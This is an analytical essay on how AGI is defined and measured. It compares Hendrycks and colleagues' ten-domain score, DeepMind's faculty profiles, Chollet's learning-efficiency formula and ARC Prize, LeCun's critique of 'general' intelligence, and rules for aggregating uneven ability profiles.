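| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Within each domain, a model earns points by passing thresholds. A model that scores over 95% on a set of school word problems earns both arithmetic points, provided it has not memorised the answers. The test for induction is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. A model gets no points if it does worse than the average person, one if it does better, and two if it reaches the 90th percentile. It takes the test once with pictures and once with verbal descriptions, for a maximum of four points. Some thresholds are all-or-nothing. The two points for visual reasoning require over 80% on each of five tests, including ClockBench, which tests clock reading. A model with the best ClockBench score of September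 2026, 66.7%, would earn neither point.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat most of these datasets as necessary evidence, not as the definition. They want graders to add better tests as they appear, and to rephrase questions in case a developer has trained on them. This makes the score harder to game than a fixed benchmark, but two careful graders could reach different totals.

The level required also varies from item to item. For listing uses of a pencil in a minute, it is that of a typical well-educated adult. For science, it is the top mark in an American advanced high-school exam, which about a fifth of candidates or fewer achieve. For induction, it is the 90th percentile. Very few well-educated adults would score 100, the score that signifies AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this when they describe the maximum as the level of a highly proficient person who has mastered every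 dimension tested. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

GPT-5 got full marks in two domains and less than half marks in five. It is now an old model, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project's website. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* also relies on GPT-5's total of 57%. Khoja has added a note to his essay with Hiscott saying that newer models make him more confident that some system will reach 95%, but he gives no new score. The 57% total is therefore a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra, which might do much better in some domains and no better in others.

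### Memory and its substitutes

The score of zero for long-term memory storage matters most to the bottleneck argument. In these tests, an examiner teaches the model something, waits for 48 hours' or a week's worth of other activity, and then asks about it in a new session where the model cannot access the earlier conversation. The material includes an invented cipher, a 3,000-word story, a phone number, and instructions such as always using the Oxford comma. For a list of 10 to 20 words, the model must recall at least 90% of them and add almost no others.

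Developers normally stop training a model before they release it, so what users tell it doesn't change its parameters. Users get round this with the context window, the text a model can take in at once. A programmer can put an entire codebase into it, and the model will appear to know the project. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, that too much text overloads the model's attention, and that the method fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. Another workaround is retrieval, where software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this supplies facts, but argue that it cannot replace a memory of the system's own experience. Henning's *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week.

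The test results are good evidence that the models of 2025 had a serious gap in long-term memory, but weaker evidence that no workaround counts as real memory. If a system writes a note, finds it a week later and uses it correctly, it has done much of what the tests are meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept an add-on module as real memory if it kept adjusting the model's weights, because it would integrate new experience with the rest of what the model knows. That is a sensible reason to prefer such a module to notes for skills, which are hard to write down. It is less convincing for phone numbers and grocery lists, which also appear in the tests and which people routinely write down.

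The total score can also hide the kind of gap it was meant to reveal. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues list ten abilities and do not add them into a single score. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. The framework applies regardless of how a system works internally. For example, its test of memory is how well the system keeps track of information over time, whether or not the mechanism resembles a brain's.

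Measurement has three stages:

1. **Test the system.** Evaluators give it a wide range of tasks, each aimed at a particular faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning that developers and the public have not seen them, and an independent body should audit both the tasks and the results. Difficulty and format should vary, because a model may do unusually well or badly on one style of question.
2. **Test people.** A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
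3. **Build a profile.** For each faculty, evaluators work out what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms, and how uncertain that figure is.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the result with three hypothetical systems. The first scores below the human median in at least one of the ten faculties, and they expect it to struggle in some real situations. The second beats the median in all ten and would probably do well in many situations. The third reaches the 99th percentile in all ten, so it matches almost anyone in the sample, though they would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They say that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten cannot match the generality of human intelligence, but they do not say which profile would make a system AGI.

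So far the framework is a method of measurement, and it does not include a full profile of any real model. Many of the tests did not exist when it was published. Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 competition alongside it to create tests for the half of the profile that had no adequate measures: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Results were due on 1 June.

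### Consistency and reliability

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has asked for more from an AGI than a minimum level in each ability. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he asked for "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks". At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he complained that models win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can fail at elementary mathematics if someone words the question a certain way. "A truly general intelligent system shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness," he said, according to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years* also reports him saying that systems are very poor at some things, "including sometimes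 the same thing" they are good at.

"Consistent" can mean several things here. A system might be equally good at mathematics and planning, it might handle easy problems in every field where it can handle hard ones, or it might give the same answer however a person words the question. People are far from consistent in the first sense. Hassabis used the second sense when an interviewer asked whether humans are jagged as well. *Modern systems good but inconsistent*, by Das, quotes him as saying "Humans are not jagged in that way." He added that an expert will not make a mistake on a trivial problem. Experts do make such mistakes, but they usually notice when someone points them out, and few mathematicians fail at arithmetic because of the phrasing. The complaint about inconsistency is strongest when small changes to a problem affect a model's performance on the same skill, because this casts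 doubt on whether the model has the skill at all.

Hassabis also sets the standard much higher than Hendrycks and colleagues do. He requires a system to have all human cognitive capabilities, including creativity, and Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that general intelligence should mean "performing across the board at the PhD level", which no person does. In New Delhi he proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that by October 2026, when he was DeepMind's chair, he still required the full range of human cognition and original thought. His standard compares a system with the best that humanity has produced, so a system could fail it and still match a well-educated adult in every faculty.

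Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, puts more weight on reliability. In a talk quoted by R&D World, he said that people who study language models systematically will see that "they do stupid things all the time". His examples include models that could not label the parts of an elephant, drew five hands when asked for three, and produced wiring diagrams that might kill someone who followed them. He thinks the cause is structural, because models often have trouble with things unlike those they were trained on. He says he wrote about this problem in 1998. He did not set a minimum success rate in these remarks, and he doubts that AGI is the right goal for now.

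A list of mistakes doesn't show how often a system makes them. But unreliability can matter more than an average score suggests. If a job has 100 steps, and a system gets each one right 99% of the time but never catches its own errors, its chance of completing the whole job is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. People make mistakes too, and manage long jobs largely by noticing and fixing them. A reliability requirement should therefore cover both how often a system makes mistakes and whether it recovers from them.

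### People with a severe deficit

The main objection to requiring human level in every basic ability is that many plainly intelligent people would not meet the requirement. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme gives ten points out of 100 for visual processing and four for visual working memory. Someone blind from birth would get little or nothing for either, so their total would be at most about 86, yet nobody would say that they lack general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues allow for this case, noting that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

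Memory is a harder case for this view. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events. His IQ stayed at least average, and he could hold a conversation and do crosswords. He had much the same memory gap as GPT-5, yet it seems wrong to conclude that the operation removed his general intelligence.

If the floor is high, the objection applies to most people, not only to unusual patients. Suppose a person's scores in the ten faculties follow normal distributions, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Each score can then be written as $X_i = Z_i - Z_0$, where $Z_0, \dots, Z_{10}$ are independent random numbers from one normal distribution. All ten scores are above the median exactly when $Z_0$ is the smallest of the eleven numbers, which has a 1 in 11 chance. The other ten people in eleven have at least one below-median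 score, which Burnell and colleagues describe as a significant weakness. The correlation is invented, but no plausible value would put most people above the median in every faculty.

Defenders can lower the required level to the bottom of the normal adult range, which most people reach in every faculty. They can also point out that Molaison needed care for the rest of his life. His reasoning was intact, but he could not have held an ordinary job because he would not have remembered what he had done the day before. This is what the bottleneck argument predicts. A person can have general intelligence and still lack the versatility of a typical adult, and Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by that versatility. The objection therefore refutes the claim that a system with a severe gap has no general intelligence, but it does not refute a definition of AGI as something that can do what a typical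 adult can do.

The comparison with Molaison also does little to support the case for GPT-5. Molaison had one profound deficit in an otherwise normal mind, but GPT-5 lost most of the available points in half of the domains. The comparison would suit a future model that got full marks in nine domains and none in memory.

Blind people also show that a workaround can really make up for a missing ability. Braille and screen readers give a blind lawyer access to nearly everything a sighted colleague can read, and nobody calls the lawyer's competence an illusion. By the same standard, a machine's competence is not an illusion if its workaround succeeds across the full range of relevant tasks. The suspicion that Hendrycks and colleagues express is justified if the workaround fails on long or unfamiliar tasks, but only testing can show whether it does.

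### Whether human faculties are the right parts

Factor analysis groups abilities by how people differ, so it is a poor way to find an ability that hardly varies because nearly every adult has it. Judging whether a car will fit between two others may be such an ability. Most adults find these questions easy, but GPT-6 Astra often gets them wrong. A machine could reach the minimum level in all ten domains and still lack an ability so common in people that designers of intelligence tests have never needed to measure it.

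The groupings may not carry over to machines either. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning tests strongly predict people's other scores but may not do so for AI, so they weight all ten domains equally. They cite Ilić and Gignac (2024), among others, for finding that models' capabilities rise closely with the computing power used in pre-training. That pattern distinguishes large models from small ones but doesn't show what separate parts either kind has.

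The two frameworks also divide human ability differently, although both start from psychology. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a full domain, while Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. A slow but otherwise capable system could therefore meet every minimum in Burnell's framework but fail the one for speed in Hendrycks's. Burnell and colleagues also treat learning, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread related tests across other domains.

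Even within one scheme, a low score may be attributed to the wrong ability. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a Raven's-style test when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures. Enlarging another set of visual puzzles, without changing their logic, made models do much worse. Both results suggest that some apparent failures of reasoning are failures of perception. The distinction matters to a developer deciding what to fix, but it doesn't help a user who needs the puzzle solved from a picture.

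Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will not matter for machines. Attention may be one, since they define it as focusing cognitive resources and consider it critical when those resources are limited. Machines also have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings by laser ranging. Burnell and colleagues say it has yet to be shown empirically whether a weakness in a given faculty stops a system from doing real work. Evaluators could test this by measuring each faculty separately and checking whether low scores predict failure on tasks that are supposed to need it. If systems with a low score in some faculty did those tasks as well as people, there would be no reason to require a minimum score for that faculty.

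## The view that general intelligence is the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks

Breadth of skill and minimum scores both measure what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that neither measures intelligence, because developers can produce skill at any task they know about in advance, either by building knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying so much training data that the program seldom encounters anything new. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, played the equivalent of 45,000 years of games against itself and beat the world champions in 2019. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

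A high score on a known task may reflect the developers' intelligence or the size of their budget rather than the system's own ability to learn. Developers cannot prepare a system for a task that nobody foresaw, so a system that quickly becomes good at one must have worked something out for itself. Unforeseen tasks also matter in practice, because jobs, tools and rules keep changing. A system that handles only what its developers prepared it for will need their help again after each change.

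This argument shows that skill and intelligence are different, but skill can still be evidence of intelligence. Developers can prepare a program for one game, but they could not feasibly prepare it separately for every question in mathematics, law and medicine. Very broad skill therefore suggests that a system has found methods that carry over from one problem to another. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, similarly doubts that intelligence is just the ability to acquire skills efficiently, but finds it hard to deny that acquiring them efficiently is a sign of intelligence.

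### Degrees of generalisation

A situation can be new to a system without being new to the people who built it. A chess program may never have met a certain position, but its programmers wrote rules that cover every position. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalisation" for success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. He also separates four degrees of generalisation:

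| Degree | What the system can cope with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | No uncertainty at all | A noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every possible game |
| Local | New items from a familiar source, within a known task | An image classifier given new photographs like those in its training data |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide family of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
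| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

When Chollet wrote "On the Measure of Intelligence", machine learning had mostly dealt with local generalisation. He reserves the term "general intelligence" for extreme generalisation, and he thinks researchers should measure progress towards it by comparing AI systems with people.

### The formula

Chollet's measure relies on algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a string $s$, written $H(s)$, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a line of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. $H(s \mid r)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$ when given $r$ as input.

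Take a task $T$ and a required level of skill $\theta_T$. Let $S$ be the shortest program that reaches that level. The system learns from a curriculum $C$, which is a series of examples and feedback, and $R$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the curriculum alone. $R$ fits the practice questions, so to speak, but it may fail the exam. The generalisation difficulty of the task is

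$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid R)}{H(S)}.$$

Suppose $S$ is 100 bits long, and a programmer who already has $R$ would need another 20 bits to specify it. The difficulty is then $20/100 = 0.2$. It would be 0 if the practice questions gave the whole solution away and 1 if they were no help. (Chollet's prose describes this quantity as the share of the solution that $R$ explains, but his formula gives the share that $R$ leaves unexplained.)

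The developer-aware version also takes account of $A_0$, the system as it was before it started on the curriculum:

$$GD_A = \frac{H(S \mid R, A_0)}{H(S)}.$$

Whatever the developer built in therefore no longer counts as difficult. Two more quantities describe what the system had to work with. Its priors, $P$, are the share of the solution that it contained from the start. Its experience, $E$, is the useful information it received along the way:

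$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid A_0)}{H(S)}, \qquad E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \big[ H(S \mid A_t) - H(S \mid A_t, d_t) \big].$$

Here $A_t$ is the state of the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data that arrives at that step. Irrelevant data and information the system already holds add nothing to $E$. If the system loses information and later receives it again, that information counts again.

The intelligence of the system is then

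$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD_A}{P + E} \right].$$

The average covers all the tasks in a chosen scope. $\omega_T$ is the weight that an evaluator gives to task $T$, and $p_C$ is the probability of curriculum $C$. The sum includes only curricula after which the system reaches the required skill. A system scores highly if it becomes good at tasks that differ a lot from its training, despite starting with little relevant knowledge and getting little practice.

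Three imaginary systems can all reach the required skill on the 100-bit task. For simplicity, each has one curriculum, and $\omega_T$ and $\theta_T$ are both 1.

| System | $GD_A$ | $P$ | $E$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.05 |
| System whose developer supplied the missing 20 bits | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The quick learner gets the missing 20 bits from clues in the examples, although a rule could fit those examples without using the clues. The slow learner gets the bits too, but it keeps losing information and needs to see the same things repeatedly. The last system scores zero because its developer supplied exactly the part that was hard to work out. An evaluator who looked only at final performance would rate all three the same.

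The formula still requires someone to choose the tasks and their weights, and equally plausible choices can give very different results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised the same problem about thresholds.

### Why nobody can compute it

No program can calculate the complexity $H$ of every string. Suppose a $c$-bit program could. A programmer could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is greater than some huge number $N$. This search program would need about $c$ bits for the calculator, about $\log_2 N$ bits to write down $N$, and a few more for the search. If $N$ is large enough, that total is much smaller than $N$. The search program would then have printed a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

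Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but there may always be a shorter program that nobody has found. Chollet mentions a computable approximation but does not supply one for real systems. In practice, researchers use a benchmark instead of the formula, and Chollet designed the first version of ARC-AGI for that purpose. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

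The design tries to control each part of the formula. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles assume only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object and simple counting, which children typically acquire before age four. This limits the role of priors. The solver usually sees about three examples, which limits experience. Every puzzle follows a different rule, and the official test puzzles are private, so developers should not be able to prepare for them.

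These controls are only approximate. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small model that the company's researchers redesigned around the puzzles' two-dimensional grids, the kind of built-in help the formula would count against it. A large language model also starts the test with everything it learned in training. The benchmark score doesn't subtract built-in help or prior training, so it measures skill on unfamiliar puzzles, and evaluators have to infer the efficiency.

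### What would count as AGI

ARC Prize now defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do. Another ARC Prize wording requires only a system that "can match the learning efficiency of humans". The word "any" makes the first definition stricter, since a system that cannot learn one human skill fails it even if it learns others unusually fast.

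Chollet suggested a more practical test in December 2024, under which AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. GPT-6 Astra would fail today, because people find the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* easy and the model gets nearly half of them wrong. But the test also penalises gaps in existing skill. A system that learned as fast as a person but had no experience of parked cars could fail on questions about them and still meet the definition. Failing the test is therefore evidence that a system doesn't meet the definition, but not proof. A system that learned as efficiently as people would be unlikely to keep such gaps for long.

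### Whether people are general at all

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, agrees that learning matters more than existing skill, but he rejects the word "general". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and AGI "kind of a misnomer". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his stronger comments on a podcast in December 2025. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues set out the full argument two months later.

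They say that evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, and that people think their own intelligence is general only because they cannot see their blind spots. Walking feels easier than chess, but for computers it is harder. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because an ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better. Other animals also have abilities that people lack, such as finding their way by echoes.

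Chollet accepts that human intelligence is specialised. His example is that people are remarkably good at drawing a short route through a set of points on a page, but do worse than a very simple rule when asked to find the longest route.

These examples show that human ability is limited, but they are weaker evidence that human *learning* is narrow. Carlsen mastered chess, which played no part in human evolution, and people have also learned calculus, Braille and how to fly helicopters. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt well within the range of tasks they evolved to address. That range must be very wide if it includes calculus; otherwise, people can also adapt well outside it.

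### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to a mathematical result, the No Free Lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a version for search algorithms in 1997, and a small example illustrates the version for learning. Suppose a hidden rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of four inputs, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. A learner sees the answers for three inputs and has to predict the fourth. Whatever the three answers are, exactly two rules fit them, one giving 0 for the fourth input and the other giving 1. If all 16 rules are equally likely, every learner is right half the time on average, whether it looks for patterns, ignores the examples or tosses a coin.

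The result depends on the assumption that every rule is equally likely, and almost all possible rules have no pattern to learn. A list of yes-or-no answers for a million inputs takes a million bits, and fewer than one such list in a thousand has a description that is more than ten bits shorter. Chollet points out that the problems people face are not a uniform sample of all possible problems, since the laws of physics make the universe a specialised environment. A learner can do well on problems with the regularities of the real world and do worse only on patternless problems that hardly ever come up. The theorem therefore allows for a learner that quickly learns every task of practical interest, though it rules out one that beats all others on every conceivable problem.

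Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with a finite supply of energy will do better if it concentrates on a few tasks than if it spreads itself over infinitely many. This claim is separate from the theorem, and it is fair if the tasks have nothing in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on one task can help with another when the two share structure. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. OpenAI's ten mathematical advances, by contrast, came from a general-purpose model.

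They accept that a broad system might match a specialist if it contains specialised parts, and some language models route different inputs to different parts of the network. This concession makes the claim hard to refute, because a defender could describe any successful generalist as a collection of specialists.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of AGI. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that they cannot. They would measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They think that one system need not do everything, and that protein folding and laundry folding, for example, should be left to different systems.

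They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they differ from him in thinking that calling a limited range of tasks "general" is a contradiction. They also do not want to use human performance as the standard, as he does, because machines can surpass it without imitating people. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work, because testing for it would require an ever-growing list of tasks.

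Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal has much the same problem. To show that a system can learn to exceed people at *any* task, evaluators would need a very large sample of tasks, and the proposal leaves open how to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful. Learning speed is also easier to inflate than Chollet's efficiency. A system that already contains most of a solution will appear to learn it very fast. Chollet's formula corrects for this by including prior knowledge in the denominator, but a measure of speed does not. This matters a lot when comparing the intelligence of two systems, but hardly matters when speed is an engineering goal, since a company that wants a task done does not care where the speed came from.

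### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis replied publicly in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", The Decoder reported. Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In a 2007 paper, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used "universal intelligence" for the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. Hassabis makes a weaker claim about people. He says the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, so it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

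Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. They say that even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis is right that the No Free Lunch argument concerns a universal standard that most definitions of AGI do not set. But the Turing machine is a poor standard for general intelligence. A laptop with enough extra memory could run any program, but it might not be able to find the right program for an unfamiliar task. Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that limits on time and memory matter. ARC Prize's definition avoids both problems by restricting the tasks to skills that people can learn and requiring the system to learn them at a human rate.

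The remaining dispute is mostly about what "general" means. In January 2026, a month after the exchange, Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that both men thought large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, even though they disagreed about whether human intelligence is general.

### What this means for uneven systems

If intelligence is the ability to learn, the unevenness of a system's existing skills does little to determine whether it is AGI. A system that cannot yet read a clock or judge a parking space could still be AGI, provided it could learn these tasks with about as much practice as a person needs. But it would not qualify if it could do every job that exists today and could not learn a new one. In Chollet's formula, skill that a system has from the start adds to $P$, which lowers its score.

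In their comparison with chess masters in Nature, Chen and colleagues said that a master's ability is the same whether it took one year or ten to reach. On the learning view, the two players are equally good at chess, but how much intelligence each one's achievement shows depends on how long it took.

Applied to people, however, this view excludes some of what most people would call intelligence. A retired surgeon, for example, may learn new things slowly but still make excellent judgements in difficult cases. Psychologists separate fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. Chollet describes his benchmark as a test of fluid intelligence. He makes a strong case for measuring it, but that is not a reason to deny that the surgeon's knowledge is also part of intelligence.

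Unevenness is also a problem for this view, because a system can have gaps in its ability to learn as well as in its skills. It might learn games faster than any person but learn to interpret facial expressions much more slowly than people do. Chollet's formula would average the two, while ARC Prize's requirement that the system learn *any* human skill would exclude it from counting as AGI.

### Prior experience

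People bring prior experience to unfamiliar tasks. A thirty-year-old has been awake for about 175,000 hours, and evolution shaped the brain before that. If she learns a new video game in ten minutes, those ten minutes are a tiny part of the experience behind her performance.

The same is true of a language model, on a different scale. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for every waking hour would hear about 1.6 billion words in thirty years. Developers train large models on trillions. But people also see, touch and move, and these experiences carry far more raw data than text does, so it is unclear whether a person or a model has had more experience overall.

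Chollet's formula handles prior experience better than a simple count does, because it includes only information relevant to the task. Dinner-table conversation, for example, does not help a person or a model much with an abstract puzzle. But years of varied experience may also teach a learner how to explore, test guesses and notice patterns. That knowledge helps with nearly every task, and nobody has a way to measure it in bits.

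ARC Prize avoids the difficulty in its games by counting actions from the first move. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, in a setup that kept its earlier reasoning available. This is good evidence that the model can learn from little experience of the game, but weaker evidence of overall efficiency in Chollet's sense, because the count excludes what the model and the people already knew.

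### Learning without changing the weights

A released model can learn from the text in its context window even though its weights (the adjustable numbers in its network) normally stay fixed, because each token it produces depends on all of that text as well as on the weights. Suppose a user writes that "mip 3" gives 7 and "mip 5" gives 11, then asks for "mip 10". If the model works out that the rule is to double the number and add one, it will answer 21. It has then learned a new operation from two examples without any change to its weights, though it can no longer perform the operation if the user deletes the examples.

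Other systems do change their weights when given a new task. Test-time training, for example, trains a network further on the few examples in a single puzzle before the network answers. Chollet and colleagues credit this method for the top scores in the ARC Prize competitions of 2024 and 2025. One entry, CompressARC, started each puzzle with random weights and learned only from that puzzle.

Learning in the weights does not always last longer than learning in context. CompressARC trains its weights afresh for every puzzle, whereas a language model can save its notes to a file and read them again a week later. In Chollet's formula, the state $A_t$ can include notes and earlier conversation as well as a network, so learning in context counts as learning.

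The more serious limitation is how much a system can learn in context. Hassabis lists continual learning among the things that AGI still needs. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* summarises his view that people learn at every moment, while models learn only when a new training run happens. That contrast is too sharp, because models also learn in context, but the context window limits how much they can learn this way. At about 200 tokens a minute, a window of a million tokens would hold around 83 hours of speech. An apprentice electrician hears that much in a few weeks, and the training lasts for years. A system can also keep notes outside the window, though these work less well for skills than for facts.

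Henry Molaison formed almost no new memories after his brain surgery. Chollet's formula would still give him full credit for any new problem he solved, even if he soon forgot it, because the measurement ends once the required skill has been shown. ARC Prize's definition is more demanding, because many of the skills that people can acquire, such as surgery or a foreign language, take years of cumulative practice. A system that learned quickly but could not build on what it had learned would never acquire them.

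## How an uneven profile is turned into a yes or no

An evaluator who tests a system on ten abilities gets ten scores, but whether the system is AGI is a yes-or-no question. An aggregation rule turns the scores into one number or a verdict. Two people who agree on every score can still disagree about the verdict if they use different rules.

### Two profiles and five rules

Suppose evaluators compare two systems with a large sample of adults on ten faculties. The uneven system reaches the 99th percentile in nine faculties and the 5th in the other. The flat system is at the 60th percentile in all ten. The table gives each system's overall score under five rules and shows whether it would pass at a threshold of 50 or 70.

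| Rule | Uneven system | Flat system | Passes at 50 | Passes at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by ten | 89.6 | 60 | Both | Uneven only |
| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the tenth root | 73.4 | 60 | Both | Uneven only |
| Harmonic mean: divide ten by the sum of the reciprocals | 34.4 | 60 | Flat only | Neither |
| Minimum: take the lowest score | 5 | 60 | Flat only | Neither |
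| Nine in ten: take the highest level that nine faculties reach | 99 | 60 | Both | Uneven only |

With the threshold at 50, the uneven system passes under three rules and fails under two. The mean also depends on the scale. The system's ten percentile scores have a mean of 89.6. In standard deviations, the 99th percentile is 2.33 above the average and the 5th is 1.64 below it, so the mean of the ten scores is 1.93, which corresponds to the 97th percentile.

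Four of these rules belong to one family, the power means. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and an exponent $p$,

$$M_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean and $p = -1$ the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the minimum as $p$ falls without limit. The lower the exponent, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. The two invented systems tie when $p$ is about −0.38, so anyone who prefers one to the other is implicitly choosing an exponent above or below that value.

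*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies this family of means to the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5. With Fourati's inputs, the arithmetic mean is 58 (one point above the total of 57 given earlier), the geometric mean is 16 and the harmonic mean is 0. Fourati then averages the results for all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

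The geometric mean of 16 is mostly an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, and the geometric mean of any list that includes a zero is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. Using a hundredth instead would give about 39, and a trillionth would give about 4. Fourati also points out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, which were roughly 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. This is weak support for the 24, because there is no particular reason for a percentage on one set of puzzles to match an average over ten domains.

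A better argument for a strict rule is that developers would have to deal with a system's worst gap to raise its score. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 instead of 0 for memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would go from 16 to about 55. A developer who wanted a higher arithmetic mean could ignore memory and raise whichever other scores were easiest.

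Strict rules also depend heavily on how finely abilities are divided. Each of the ten domain scores is a sum of smaller scores. When Fourati used a weighted geometric mean inside the domains as well, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70 to 19, and its hearing score fell from 60 to nearly 0. Under the minimum rule, splitting an ability into parts can never raise the overall score and will often lower it, and with enough parts, every person would score near zero on at least one.

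*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is stricter still. It sets a threshold for each family of abilities, and a system must meet all of them to reach a level. A system's score in each family is its worst result on any set of tests for that family. Separate thresholds are sensible because evaluators could set a lower one for speed than for reasoning. But a system could lose its level just because somebody wrote another test, even if it had not become worse at anything.

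Evidence about real work could help people choose a rule. In the simple model used earlier, every task needs three of the ten faculties. If a task requires at least the 50th percentile in each of the three, the uneven system can do 70% of the tasks and the flat system can do them all. If it requires the 90th percentile, the uneven system can still do 70%, but the flat system can do none. A system's lowest score is therefore a good guide to whether it can do ordinary work without help, but a poor guide to whether it can do any expert work.

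### The wording of published thresholds

Few definitions of AGI give a formula for turning an uneven profile into a yes or no, but words such as "most" and "any" serve the same purpose. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to most economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), uses "most cognitive tasks". METR, which evaluates AI systems, surveys several definitions and adopts a stricter one in *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) criticises the common phrase "any intellectual task a human can". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) includes an even more demanding definition in its collection.

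| Definition | Kind of task | How many | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Most | "Humans" |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" level | Cognitive tasks | Most | The median skilled adult |
| METR's definition | Non-physical work, including projects that take months | The vast majority | Expert level |
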